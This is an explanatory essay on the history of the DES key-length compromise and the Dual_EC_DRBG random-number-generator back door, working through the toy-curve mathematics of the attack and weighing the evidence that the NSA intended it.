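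These contests proved that a search was possible, but they were no use to a spy. Diffie points out that professional codebreakers have to keep their work private and need equipment under their own control. In the summer of 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US online civil liberties group, showed that such equipment was affordable. It built a search machine with two companies, Cryptography Research and Advanced Wireless Technologies, according to the project's page, *DES Key Search Project*. NIST puts the cost at about $130,000 and Landau at $250,000, perhaps because the lower figure covers only the hardware. The machine needed 4.5 days on average to find a key, but it broke its first message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. In January 1999 the same machine and 100,000 networked PCs found another key in 22 hours.

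At the EFF machine's speed, finding a 64-bit key would have taken more than three years on average, and finding a 48-bit key about 25 minutes.

### Triple DES and the end of the standard

Users who needed more than 56 bits could encrypt more than once, and the 1976 workshop had relied heavily on this. Morris said that running two DES chips in series would double the effective key. Landau explains why it doesn't. Suppose the bank machine encrypts each block with key A and then with key B. An attacker who knows one message encrypts it under every possible A and stores the results. He then decrypts the intercepted version under every possible B, looks for matches, and checks each matching pair of keys against a second message. This takes about 2⁵⁷ operations, twice as many as trying every key for ordinary DES, instead of the 2¹¹² that a doubled key should require. He would have to store 2⁵⁶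 results, more than half a million terabytes, so the advice was sound enough for 1976, but it would not have protected data for decades.

Triple DES, which encrypts three times, withstands this attack. NIST gives it an effective key of 112 or 168 bits, depending on whether the user has two or three different keys, although Landau rates the two-key version at about 56 bits. NIST says that NBS and Tuchman knew in the 1970s that users could run DES three times, but that NBS did not stress this when it answered its critics. The revised standard recommended Triple DES in 1999. Triple DES was slow in software because it does three times the work of DES on every block. NIST was already running a competition for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard, and it withdrew DES in 2005.

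### Who could have searched the keys before 1998?

Going by the 1976 estimates, any government with a good electronics industry and $20 million to $200 million to spend could probably have built a key-search machine during the 1980s. By 1993 a large company could have built one. The NSA had the most obvious motive, since it had argued for a key short enough to search.

An internal NSA history of communications security, written around 1981 and classified at the time, states that the agency was not breaking DES. The author claimed not to know whether it could, and added that he wouldn't tell if he did, because either answer would help opponents judge the NSA's abilities. He also wrote that the agency still knew no attack better than trying all 2⁵⁶ keys, and that its Director had approved DES for some classified traffic. The Director is unlikely to have done that if he expected the Soviet Union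 to read it. This is decent evidence that the NSA was not routinely searching keys in 1981. But the author worked on protecting communications and may not have known everything the interception staff were doing.

There is much less evidence for the years between 1981 and 1998. Neither the 1981 history nor Johnson's describes a working search machine, but censors removed parts of both before release. Victims would not have noticed an attack, because the attacker tests keys on his own equipment against a copy of the message. I suspect at least one agency had a search machine by the early 1990s, because the price had fallen so far and DES traffic included much of the world's banking, but no public document confirms this.

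### Was it a fair compromise?

The case for the compromise is that everyone could see how short the key was. Diffie worked out that it was too short as soon as NBS published the cipher, and he and Hellman publicly estimated the cost of breaking it. Ruth Davis, who ran the NBS programme, pointed out that DES would protect data that had never been protected. For a bank worried about thieves in 1980, 56 bits were enough, and the S-boxes left no shortcut that would spare a thief from paying for a search of the keys.

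Users could see how long the key was but not why that length had been chosen. They knew that the NSA had examined DES and found it sound, and many would have assumed that this judgement covered the key length. Most customers could not judge between Hellman's estimate that a key search would take one day and the government's estimate of 17,000 years. If NBS had said openly that the NSA wanted a key it might one day be able to search, more users might have asked for Triple DES from the start.

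The compromise also got worse with time. Search machines became cheaper every year, while banks and manufacturers kept buying equipment built around DES, which made the standard more expensive to replace. NIST conceded in its own retrospective that the critics were right about the progress of electronics. By 1998 Diffie expected people to go on using DES for decades because they had spent so much on it. Replacing the equipment would not protect old messages, because anyone who had recorded DES traffic in the 1980s could now decrypt it.

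## How does the Dual_EC_DRBG back door work?

Dual_EC_DRBG computes its output from two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which are linked by a number d. Anyone who knows d and sees about 32 bytes of output can work out what the generator will produce next. Nobody can feasibly compute d from P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have started from d and kept it. *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, a conference presentation by the Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson, described this attack in August 2007.

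### Multiplying points

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. Cryptographers do the arithmetic modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 17, the point (5, 1) lies on this curve, because 5³ + 2 × 5 + 2 is 137, which leaves a remainder of 1, and 1² is also 1.

There is a rule for adding two points, and the result is always another point on the curve. (On an ordinary graph, a line through two points meets the curve at a third, and the sum is that third point with the sign of y reversed.) Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times, so 3Q is Q + Q + Q. The example curve has 19 points, counting an extra one that behaves like zero. If Q is (5, 1), its multiples are all the others:

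| Multiple | Point | Multiple | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Q | (5, 1) | 18Q | (5, 16) |
| 2Q | (6, 3) | 17Q | (6, 14) |
| 3Q | (10, 6) | 16Q | (10, 11) |
| 4Q | (3, 1) | 15Q | (3, 16) |
| 5Q | (9, 16) | 14Q | (9, 1) |
| 6Q | (16, 13) | 13Q | (16, 4) |
| 7Q | (0, 6) | 12Q | (0, 11) |
| 8Q | (13, 7) | 11Q | (13, 10) |
| 9Q | (7, 6) | 10Q | (7, 11) |

The multiples of Q repeat after 19Q, so 20Q is Q and 30Q is 11Q. The two points in each row are negatives of each other, so they have the same x-coordinate.

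Multiplying a point by a number is fast even when the number is enormous, because a computer can keep doubling the point (Q, 2Q, 4Q, 8Q) and add the multiples it needs. The smallest curve in the Dual_EC_DRBG standard, P-256, has about 2²⁵⁶ points, and a multiplication on it takes a few hundred such steps. Finding s from Q and sQ is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Anyone can look up s in the table for the example curve, but on P-256 the best known method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, as many as trying every 128-bit key. Much of today's public-key cryptography depends on multiplication being so much faster than reversing it.

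### The algorithm

The generator's internal state is a secret number s. Write x(A) for the x-coordinate of a point A. To produce a block of output, the generator does the following:

1. It multiplies P by the state and takes the x-coordinate, x(sP), as the new state.
2. It multiplies Q by the new state and takes the x-coordinate, x(sQ).
3. It drops the first 16 bits of that number and outputs the rest, which on P-256 is 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

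The third step doesn't matter for the small example. Let P be (10, 6), which is 3Q, and let the seed be 1. The generator then runs like this:

| Round | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x(1P) = x(3Q) = 10 | x(10Q) = 7 |
| 2 | x(10P) = x(30Q) = x(11Q) = 13 | x(13Q) = 16 |
| 3 | x(13P) = x(39Q) = x(1Q) = 5 | x(5Q) = 9 |

The official argument for the security of Dual_EC_DRBG rests on the discrete logarithm problem. In the NIST document that specifies the algorithm, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators (Revised)*, Barker and Kelsey (2007) write that someone who sees an output cannot work out the state behind it without solving that problem. They add that Dual_EC_DRBG is the only generator in the document whose security is related to a hard problem in number theory.

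### The attack

Suppose the bank machine sends the first output, 7, as its public number and uses the next two, 16 and 9, to make the session's key. An eavesdropper sees the 7 and knows that P = dQ with d = 3. He finds the key as follows:

1. He looks for points on the curve whose x-coordinate is 7. There are two, (7, 6) and (7, 11).
2. He multiplies them by 3 and gets (13, 7) and (13, 10).
3. Both have the x-coordinate 13, which is the machine's next state.
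4. He runs the ordinary algorithm from 13 and gets 16 and then 9.

The attack works because the order of multiplication makes no difference. The machine computed its output from the point sQ. The eavesdropper multiplies that point by d to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the next state. He doesn't need to know which of the two points the machine used, because they are negatives of each other, so their multiples are too and have the same x-coordinate.

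He also never finds s. The output 7 came from state 10, but he gets to 13 without learning the 10. Barker and Kelsey's statement that an output doesn't reveal the state behind it is true, as far as anyone knows, even against someone who holds d. But that doesn't protect the bank, which also needs the next state to be secret. The attack only runs forwards, so the eavesdropper can't recover keys that the machine made before the number he saw. If the program adds nothing to the state in the meantime, though, he can follow the generator until it takes in a fresh seed. The standard allows up to 2³² blocks before that, about 129 gigabytes on P-256.

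The simplest way to know d is to choose the points. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* describes how a designer can do this when P is already fixed. In the standard, P is the curve's usual starting point, so only Q was a free choice. The designer picks a secret number e, publishes Q = eP, and computes d as the number that undoes multiplication by e. In the example, e is 13 and d is 3, because 13 × 3 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19. The standard included Q with no explanation of where it came from.

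### The missing 16 bits

On the real curve, the eavesdropper doesn't see the whole x-coordinate, because the generator drops 16 of its 256 bits. He has to try all 2¹⁶ (65,536) possible values for the missing bits. About half of these values give an x-coordinate that no point on the curve has, so he can discard them. He multiplies each of the remaining 32,000 or so points by d, which gives him a list of possible states. Then he computes the output each state would produce next and compares it with the output he can see.

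Shumow and Ferguson tested this on P-256. They didn't know d for the official Q, so they picked a random secret number, made their own Q from it and attacked a generator that used that point. They report that 32 bytes of output identified the state in every experiment, with 30 bytes used to produce a list of candidates and two to check it. That is slightly better than expected, because two bytes have 65,536 possible values, so with 32,000 candidates a wrong one should match by chance about half the time. One more byte of output would usually rule out the wrong candidates. The experiment shows that the attack works for anyone who has d, but not whether anyone has d for the official points.

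The attack would be much harder if the generator dropped more bits, since each missing byte multiplies the number of guesses by 256. Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping half of the x-coordinate, which would leave 2¹²⁸ possibilities on P-256. Using one of the standard's two larger curves gives almost no extra protection against this attack, because the generator drops only 16 bits on P-384 and 17 on P-521, so the attacker would need no more than about 131,000 guesses.

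### Who can use it

To find d, an outsider has to solve the discrete logarithm problem for P and Q. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who could do this could break elliptic-curve cryptography in general, and would hardly need the back door. A large quantum computer could do it, but nobody had one when NIST published the standard. The back door is therefore much harder for outsiders to exploit than the short DES key. It also means that critics can't settle the matter by producing d.

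But d works only for one particular pair of points, so anyone who can change Q inside a product can take over the back door. Suppose an intruder replaces the Q in the bank machine, (5, 1), with (0, 11), chosen so that P is 5 times the new Q. The machine still works, and its states are still 10, 13 and 5, because they depend only on P. Its first output is now 16 instead of 7. The intruder looks up the points with x-coordinate 16, multiplies them by 5 and gets the correct next state, 13. The original owner of the back door multiplies by 3 and gets 5, which is wrong. The change affects only a few numbers in the program, and the output looks as random as before. Someone did replace Q in network equipment from the US company Juniper Networks, as Checkoway and colleagues describe.

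### Additional input and the 2007 change

NIST's standard lets a program mix extra data, such as the time or a counter, into the generator with each request. The generator hashes this additional input to a fixed length and XORs the result with the state before the next multiplication by P. In the first version of the standard, from June 2006, this often blocked the attack, even when the eavesdropper knew the additional input.

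In the example, the generator has output 7 and its state is 10. The next request includes additional input whose hash is 6. The generator XORs 10 (1010 in binary) with 6 (0110), gets 12 (1100), and computes its next state from 12P. The eavesdropper can get 10P by multiplying the point behind the 7 by d, and he can compute 6P himself. Adding them gives him 16P instead of the 12P he needs, because XOR is not the same as addition. To turn 10P into 12P, he would have to know the state's bits in every position where the hash has a 1. On the real curve there are about 128 such positions, too many to guess.

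Additional input is optional, so it protected only the programs that used it. Even then the protection was partial, because the generator mixes the input in only once per request. If a program asked for more than 30 bytes at a time, the generator produced the second block without new input, so an eavesdropper who saw enough of a long output could still find the state. Bernstein and colleagues note that the eavesdropper would then have to guess the additional input to later requests.

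In March 2007 NIST published a revised version with one more step. At the end of each request, the generator now multiplies P by the state again and takes the x-coordinate as its new state. In the example, the state moves from 10 to 13 as soon as the machine has output 7, so the next request XORs 13 with the hash. The eavesdropper has 13 as an ordinary number, not just as a hidden multiple of P. If he knows or guesses the additional input, he can XOR 13 with its hash, 6, and keep predicting the output.

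Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* sets the two versions side by side:

| | June 2006 | March 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| No additional input | Attack works | Attack works |
| Additional input, at most 30 bytes per request | Attack fails, even if the attacker knows the input | Attack works if he can guess the input |
| Additional input, longer requests | Attack can work if he sees enough of the output and can guess later inputs | Attack works if he can guess the input |
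| Multiplications for a request of up to 30 bytes | 2 | 3 |

The official reason for the new step was backtracking resistance, not additional input. Backtracking resistance means that someone who steals the generator's current state can't use it to work out earlier outputs. Bellovin (2007), in *Fw: Revisions to NIST Special Publications*, forwarded to a cryptography mailing list a notice dated 12 March, in which Elaine Barker of NIST wrote that the step had been "inadvertently omitted" and that the generator needed it for this property. The 2006 version did lack this protection. After the machine output 7, its memory still held 10, and a thief who copied the 10 could compute x(10Q) and get the 7. With the extra step the memory holds 13, and going from 13 back to 10 requires solving a discrete logarithm.

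The critics accept that the flaw existed but doubt that it was worth fixing this way, because it exposed only the most recent block, and only until the next request. An attacker who could read the generator's memory would probably find the machine's long-term keys there too. Project Bullrun's researchers describe a simpler repair, producing the output first and updating the state afterwards. That gives full backtracking resistance with two multiplications for a short request instead of three. It would also have left the back door blocked for short requests with additional input, because the generator would have gone back to XORing the input with a number the eavesdropper doesn't have.

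They don't claim to know whether anyone intended the revision to repair the back door. Their theory is that the NSA's original design had no additional input, that NIST added it to match the other generators in the standard, and that the NSA asked for the extra step when it noticed the problem. They offer no document that confirms this. Barker's explanation is plausible, since the drafts had promised backtracking resistance all along, and adding a line at the end is an obvious way for an editor to provide it. But the diagram in the revised standard still shows the generator without the extra step, which is odd if the step had always been part of the design. The effect of the revision is certain, because anyone can work through both versions and see that the attack fails in the original and succeeds in the revision.

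### Slow and biased output

Dual_EC_DRBG would have been a poor choice even without a back door. Barker and Kelsey acknowledge that it is slower than the other generators in the standard, which use hash functions or ordinary ciphers instead of elliptic-curve arithmetic. Bernstein and colleagues say it is thousands of times slower. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier (2007) thought it too slow for anyone to use willingly.

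A slow generator is usually justified by a proof that breaking it would require solving a well-known hard problem. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006), in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*, observed that the draft standard gave only an informal discussion instead of such a proof. They also showed that the generator's output was not properly random.

The example curve shows why. Its points have only nine different x-coordinates, so a generator that outputs whole x-coordinates will never produce 1, 2, 4, 8, 11, 12, 14 or 15. Anyone who watched the output for a while would notice. Dropping some of the bits hides most of this pattern, because many points then share the same output. On P-256, an average of 65,536 points share each 240-bit output. The number for a given output can be a few hundred higher or lower, and outputs with more points come up slightly more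 often.

Schoenmakers and Sidorenko turned this into a test. They took a block, counted the points that could have produced it, and guessed that it came from Dual_EC_DRBG if the count was above average. This is right about 50.08% of the time for a single block and about 55% of the time over 4,000 blocks, a calculation that took two and a half hours on an ordinary computer. They worked out these percentages from a curve fitted to the counts for 1.32 million blocks, and acknowledged that their argument was not a strict proof. But Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, had independently reached a similar result in March 2006. His method predicted the next bit of output with an advantage of 0.0011 over guessing.

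Neither result would help a thief read a bank's messages, and Gjøsteen called the practical impact modest. Brown and Gjøsteen (2007), in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator*, argued that the bias was harmless when a program used the generator for keys or for numbers it sends in public, but not when it used the output directly to encrypt a message. The bias was more of a warning sign about the design, because the generator needed thousands of times more computation than its rivals yet failed a test that they are built to pass.

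Outputting fewer bits to remove the bias would also have closed the back door. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko calculated that their test would be impractical if the generator output 176 bits per block instead of 240. An attacker with d would then have had to guess 80 missing bits instead of 16. The standard permitted this, since a product could output any multiple of eight bits up to the maximum. But Barker and Kelsey recommended the maximum "for performance reasons", although the generator was already the slowest in the document. NIST had Gjøsteen's paper before it published the standard in June 2006, but kept the 240 bits. Later that year, *Efficient Pseudorandom Generators Based on the DDH Assumption* (Farashahi, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko, 2006) presented a modified version that did have a security proof.

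## What shows that the NSA intended the back door?

The evidence that the NSA meant to use the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG is circumstantial but strong. The agency supplied the generator and its two points, P and Q. According to one member of the standards group, it also barred him from discussing a way to choose Q that outsiders could check. It reportedly paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in its software. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA holds d, the secret number that links the two points. Former NSA employees have offered innocent explanations that fit some of the evidence well, but these mostly don't explain the ban on that discussion or the RSA deal.

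### How the generator entered three standards

ANSI's banking standards committee began a project on random numbers, called X9.82, around 1998 and got little done for several years. Kelsey recalls in a December 2013 presentation, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that X9.82 eventually became mainly a US government effort, run by NIST and the NSA with some Canadian help.

By the summer of 2003, ISO already had a draft standard for random-number generators that did not include Dual_EC_DRBG, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. Bernstein and colleagues read the more than 150 comments that countries submitted and found mostly small corrections. Only the United States objected to the whole document. Its delegation wrote that the draft lacked depth and that ISO should work from X9.82 instead, while admitting that X9.82 was unfinished too. It attached a 153-page replacement that included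 Dual_EC_DRBG, with the same P and Q that NIST later published. ISO agreed, and its 2005 standard included the generator.

The comment is weak evidence of motive, because a country can have ordinary reasons for wanting an international standard to match its own. It does show that the points existed by 2003. There is also some evidence of who was behind the submission. Slides from a NIST workshop in July 2004 referred anyone interested in the contribution to ISO to Debby Wallner, who worked for the NSA, according to Project Bullrun.

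Several NSA employees took part in that workshop, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual_EC_DRBG. His slides justified its slowness by claiming that it gave "increased assurance". None of the workshop documents named a designer. When NIST published its standard in June 2006, it listed two NIST employees, Elaine Barker and John Kelsey, as the authors. Kelsey later confirmed in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that the NSA had provided the generator and co-written the standard, and that NIST had put the NSA co-authors in the acknowledgements. The NSA's involvement would not have alarmed many people at the time, because the agency had already given NIST several algorithms, including widely used hash functions.

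### The October 2004 email

On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson answered within half an hour that P was the curve's usual starting point and Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that Q could also have been generated by a public procedure, as P was, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey forwarded the reply to a colleague at NIST. In 2014 Kelsey wrote that he had not understood at the time why it mattered.

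The "random private key" is e, which a designer can use to compute d. If the NSA made Q the way Johnson described, somebody at the agency once had the key to the back door, whether or not they kept it.

Johnson may only have been stating a mathematical fact in the email. Every point on the curve is some multiple of P, so every possible Q is "in essence" a public key, even one that nobody computed from a private key. But he went on to say that the public procedure "could also" have produced Q, which suggests that the NSA had computed it from a private key.

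The ban on discussing the idea is harder to explain away. Justin Schuh, a former NSA employee who spent close to ten years in US intelligence, argued in the podcast debate *Dual_EC_DRBG with Justin Schuh and Matthew Green* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2024) that the agency always pushes its choices without explaining them, as it did with the DES S-boxes. The comparison is partly fair, but in the 1970s the NSA was protecting a secret technique, differential cryptanalysis. In 2004 it had no technique to protect, because the method Johnson mentioned was already in published standards.

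Johnson's email is good evidence, although he did not work for the NSA and was reporting what the agency had told him. He wrote it privately, almost three years before the public controversy began, to a colleague who had asked a technical question. He had no obvious reason to invent the ban.

### What the NSA knew before NIST published

Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom, who took part in the ANSI discussions, had found the back door by January 2005, and they filed for a patent on it. They explained in their application that whoever chose the points might be able to predict the generator's output, and proposed giving that power to "trusted law enforcement agents". They also covered ways to prevent the back door, including making Q by hashing a public seed, which is close to the idea Johnson could not discuss.

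The US patent office shows applications that might affect national security to the Defense Department, which can recommend a secrecy order to keep them unpublished. Bernstein and colleagues reconstructed what happened to this one:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January 2005 | Certicom files a provisional application |
| March or April 2005 | The patent office refers it to the Defense Department |
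| 2 February 2006 | The department recommends against a secrecy order |
| March 2006 | The patent office refers the full application; the Navy has no comments |
| June 2006 | NIST publishes the standard |
| 27 July 2006 | The World Intellectual Property Organization puts the application online |
| 16 April 2007 | The NSA recommends against a secrecy order |

Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA learned of the back door by April 2005 at the latest. This goes slightly beyond the file, which mentions only the Defense Department at that date. The NSA is part of the department, but its own reply came two years later.

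Better evidence of what the agency knew comes from NIST. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the same attack to the ANSI group in 2005. The NSA replied that it had "generated (P,Q) in a secure, classified way". It wanted existing devices with those points to be eligible for FIPS validation, and thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own. So the agency knew of the attack before NIST published the standard, and defended its points without explaining how it had generated them.

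The patent file also contains some evidence that the NSA did not intend the back door. While NIST was still editing the standard, the Defense Department recommended against a secrecy order that might have kept a description of the back door out of print. An agency with a secret to guard might have been expected to ask for the order. But the officials who handled the file may have known nothing about the generator's purpose, and Certicom would have learned from an order that it had found something important.

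### Why the printed points survived

Kelsey says the obvious response to Ferguson's report would have been to generate new points by a public procedure and make those the standard ones. The ANSI group didn't do that, because its members didn't see the back door as a real threat and at least one vendor had already built a product with the NSA's points. They let implementers generate their own points instead, but as far as Kelsey knows, nobody ever did.

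The standard discouraged implementers from using their own points. Project Bullrun quotes the standard's advice to use the printed points "to avoid using potentially weak points", and a product with any other points could not get FIPS validation.

This rule is weaker evidence of intent than the email. It was already in ANSI's June 2004 draft, before anyone added the option of alternative points, and the editors may have failed to update it. Nobody has produced a document in which the NSA asks for the rule. Schuh thinks the rule is typical of government contracting, where officials treat an example as mandatory once it is written down.

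NIST had another chance to replace Q after Shumow and Ferguson made the attack public in August 2007 and Schneier warned readers of *Wired* against the generator that November. Barker wrote to Schneier that NIST had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'". But two people at NIST had received Johnson's email, with its remark about a private key, three years earlier. NIST kept the generator in the standard and, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2014), issued 73 validation certificates for products with Dual_EC_DRBG between July 2008 and March 2014.

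### The press reports of 2013

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The *Times* reported that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. It added that the agency had written the standard and pushed it on ISO, privately calling the effort "a challenge in finesse". The passage did not name Dual_EC_DRBG, but no other standard fits the description.

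Bernstein and colleagues connect the phrase to the American objection of 2003, although they think the objection was rather blunt to be called finesse. If they are right, the memo links the ISO episode to the NSA, not just to an American delegation.

These memos would be the most direct evidence, but the public has only a few quoted words from them. The phrase "appear to confirm" is the reporters' judgement, and readers have to rely on their summary. The reporters also wrote that ISO adopted the generator after NIST, when ISO published first, but this error doesn't affect the main claim.

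The agency's budget request for 2013 is available in more detail and describes the SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling Project. Cryptography Engineering's *On NSA* (2013), a blog post by the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green, puts the combined cost of a set of programmes that included tampering with standards at $250 million a year. In the request, the NSA proposed to influence "policies, standards and specifications for commercial public key technologies". In the podcast debate, Green read aloud another passage, in which the agency describes changing the designs of commercial products so that it can exploit them without customers noticing any loss of security.

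The request proves that the NSA was paying for this kind of work, and Dual_EC_DRBG fits the description closely. But it covers a year long after the standard appeared, and its published wording does not mention the generator. Schuh, who would not look at leaked documents, doubted that this one came from the defensive side of the agency, which had dealt with NIST. He is probably right, but that matters only if the two sides never worked together, and Thomas Johnson's NSA history of DES describes both sides bargaining over a single cipher.

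### The RSA contract

In December 2013 the Reuters reporter Joseph Menn revealed that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in RSA's cryptographic library, BSAFE. Menn (2014), in *Insight into the NSA's Weakening of Crypto Standards*, calls RSA the only major company to adopt the generator as a default. According to Green, RSA made it the default around 2005, before NIST issued the final standard in June 2006.

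The contract is strong evidence that the NSA wanted the generator used well beyond its own equipment, because the agency paid to make it the default in BSAFE. A government agency may well pay a supplier to support an algorithm that its own equipment needs, but a default also reaches customers who never chose it. BSAFE went into ordinary commercial products, including printers, whose buyers had no use for compatibility with the NSA's devices.

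It may also have helped keep Q in the standard. The NSA asked to keep its points for the sake of existing users, and Green believes these included BSAFE's customers. This is a guess, because Kelsey did not name the vendor that had already adopted the points, but the dates are consistent with it.

RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its product. In Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, Green writes that the company "sort of denies" the report and that the denial is unclear. Both the denial and the report could be true, since RSA could have accepted the money for an algorithm it believed was sound, perhaps because its staff trusted the NSA as readily as NIST's did. The denial is therefore more relevant to RSA's conduct than to the NSA's.

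### What the NSA's defenders say

Richard "Dickie" George, the NSA official who described the agency's changes to the S-boxes, gave the fullest defence. George, technical director of the NSA's defensive side from 2003 to 2011, said at a security conference in May 2014 that the agency wanted to use Dual_EC_DRBG itself and so needed it in a standard. He told NIST that "nobody else is gonna use it, because it looks ugly, it's really slow". He also said he had been happy for others to use their own points as long as the NSA's stayed in the standard.

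Some evidence supports parts of this account. It agrees with what Kelsey says the NSA told the ANSI group in 2005. The podcast's hosts also understood George's talk to describe a practical need for certification. The NSA wanted to use the same devices for classified and unclassified work, and unclassified work required NIST-approved algorithms. Schuh adds that the generator was built into old hardware all over the world. He calls it inexcusable to push such a legacy problem into a public standard, but he sees it as negligence.

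According to the podcast's hosts, George also said that the points came from the NSA's central supply of random numbers, which also serves nuclear command and control. Thomas Ptacek, one of the hosts, pointed out that the agency could have drawn a random e and multiplied P by it to get Q. Q would then look perfectly random, but whoever did the multiplication would know e. George's explanation clears the NSA only if the random number was the x-coordinate of Q itself.

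George challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in practice, and said that no one had done so. But a month earlier, Green, Bernstein and their colleagues had posted a paper in which they did this with several commercial libraries, showing that the attack was not only theoretical.

That same year, George wrote in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that he had never heard of a "proven weakness" linked to the NSA, "just innuendo". The mathematician Peter Woit notes in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* (2014) that George denied only that anyone had proved the back door, not that it existed. Outsiders cannot prove it while the NSA keeps the origin of the points secret.

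Michael Wertheimer, a former research director at the NSA, wrote about Dual_EC_DRBG in the *Notices* in February 2015. Many readers took his article for an official statement, and Woit quotes a headline in *The Register* that presented it as an apology for backing the generator after researchers had spotted the problem. However, Woit (2015) reports in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* that an NSA spokesperson told journalists that Wertheimer had retired before he submitted the article. In a reply in the *Notices*, Baez, Bartlett and colleagues (2015) complained that he never directly denied the back door and left out the RSA payment and the suppressed discussion of Q. Green, Schneier and Woit were among those who signed the reply.

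In Schuh's experience, the NSA would rather let a capability go unused than have the public discover it. He therefore finds it absurd that the agency would put a back door in a public document and attach its employees' names to the work, some of whom later faced threats and harassment. He also argues that the generator's main users were in the US government, so the NSA would mostly have been spying on its own government.

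This is a serious objection to the idea that the operation was well planned. It is somewhat weaker because the supposedly clumsy plan worked for years. Cryptographers had publicly described the flaw by 2007, yet the generator stayed in commercial products until 2013, and Green thinks the NSA would have got away with it if not for Snowden.

### How strong is the inference?

NIST has confirmed that the NSA supplied the points, and Kelsey's account shows that the agency knew about the danger in 2005. But the claims that it kept d and planned to use it are inferences.

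Evidence helps with those last two only if an innocent agency would have been less likely to produce it. The NSA's silence is therefore weak evidence, because the agency was just as silent about DES, where it was hiding a strength. One of Woit's readers remarked that uncertainty benefits the agency whatever the truth is, because its targets cannot tell which algorithms to trust. The FIPS rule is also weak evidence, since carelessness at NIST could explain it.

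The ban on discussing a checkable Q is much stronger evidence. NIST could have recommended a new Q generated by a public procedure and kept the NSA's Q as an option for the agency's old devices. That would have met every need that George and the agency have described, with almost no extra effort. The NSA had reason to propose this in 2004, 2005 and 2007, but there is no record that it did. The RSA payment is also evidence of intent. If the NSA had expected nobody else to use an ugly, slow generator, it would have had no reason to pay for its inclusion in a popular commercial library.

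The email, the classified points and the refusal to explain may not be independent evidence of intent, because a secretive and careless bureaucracy could have produced all three without a plan. Secrecy and carelessness don't account for the payment, though, or for memos in which the NSA apparently took credit for the weakness.

Most of the experts who have looked closely believe the NSA intended the back door. Ronald Rivest, who helped to invent the RSA algorithm, reviewed the case for NIST in 2014 and thought the standard "almost certainly" contained a back door for the NSA. Project Bullrun's *Vulnerability of the RNG ecosystem* lists the events that a deliberate attack would explain, but leaves open whether one took place.

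Rivest's view seems right. The NSA very likely kept d and promoted the generator in order to use it. It is less clear who at the agency intended this, and when. Green suggests that a small group designed the generator and that George and his colleagues vouched for it in good faith. Ptacek thinks that the agency's defensive side may have wanted a way to recover its own traffic, and that the interception side saw the opportunity later. Schuh rejects both versions, saying that the interception side does not give the defensive side orders.

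If the NSA had an innocent explanation for Q, it could strengthen its case. If it generated Q from a seed, it could publish the seed so that anyone could repeat the calculation. If it drew Q at random and kept no record, it cannot prove that it does not know d, but Woit argues that its director could at least say so under oath.

### Why the people who knew did not stop it

At least four people outside the government had found the flaw before the attack became public in August 2007: Brown, Vanstone, Ferguson and his co-author Shumow. Ferguson's warning in 2005 reached the right committee, but the committee relied heavily on the agency he was warning about. In his notes on an early draft, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" beside the passage on elliptic curves and asked "one of the NSA guys" to check it. Further on, he admitted he was "really blowing smoke".

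*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) is a report on the failure by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the expert panel, found that nobody at NIST had expertise in elliptic curves when the NSA proposed the generator, so staff spent their limited time on the parts of the standard they understood. He wrote that NIST deferred to the NSA on two red flags, either of which should have led it to remove the generator. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* quotes Rivest describing NIST's in-house expertise as "just a handful of cryptographers".

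Another panel member, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, found NIST's explanations plausible but could not rule out that the NSA had also put pressure on NIST's staff. NIST had not documented all its decisions, and the panel did not see the source documents. The NSA declined to send anyone to answer questions.

Kelsey's list of causes includes the committee's habit of playing down outside criticism. He also mentions that one of the editors, whom he does not name, championed Dual_EC_DRBG. When one member of a small group wants an algorithm and the others don't feel qualified to judge it, leaving it in is the easy choice.

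Few outsiders could have supplied the missing expertise in time. University researchers had no access to ANSI's drafts, except for the June 2004 draft, which NIST got permission to post before its workshop and took down afterwards. NIST published its own draft on 16 December 2005 and allowed six and a half weeks for comments. The academics who studied the generator in early 2006, Gjøsteen, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko, found the bias in its output and advised against using it, but they did not report the back door. Gjøsteen's paper arrived after the deadline, and NIST later left it out of its published collection of comments. NIST did act on remarks that Johnson sent at the end of March, which was also after the deadline.

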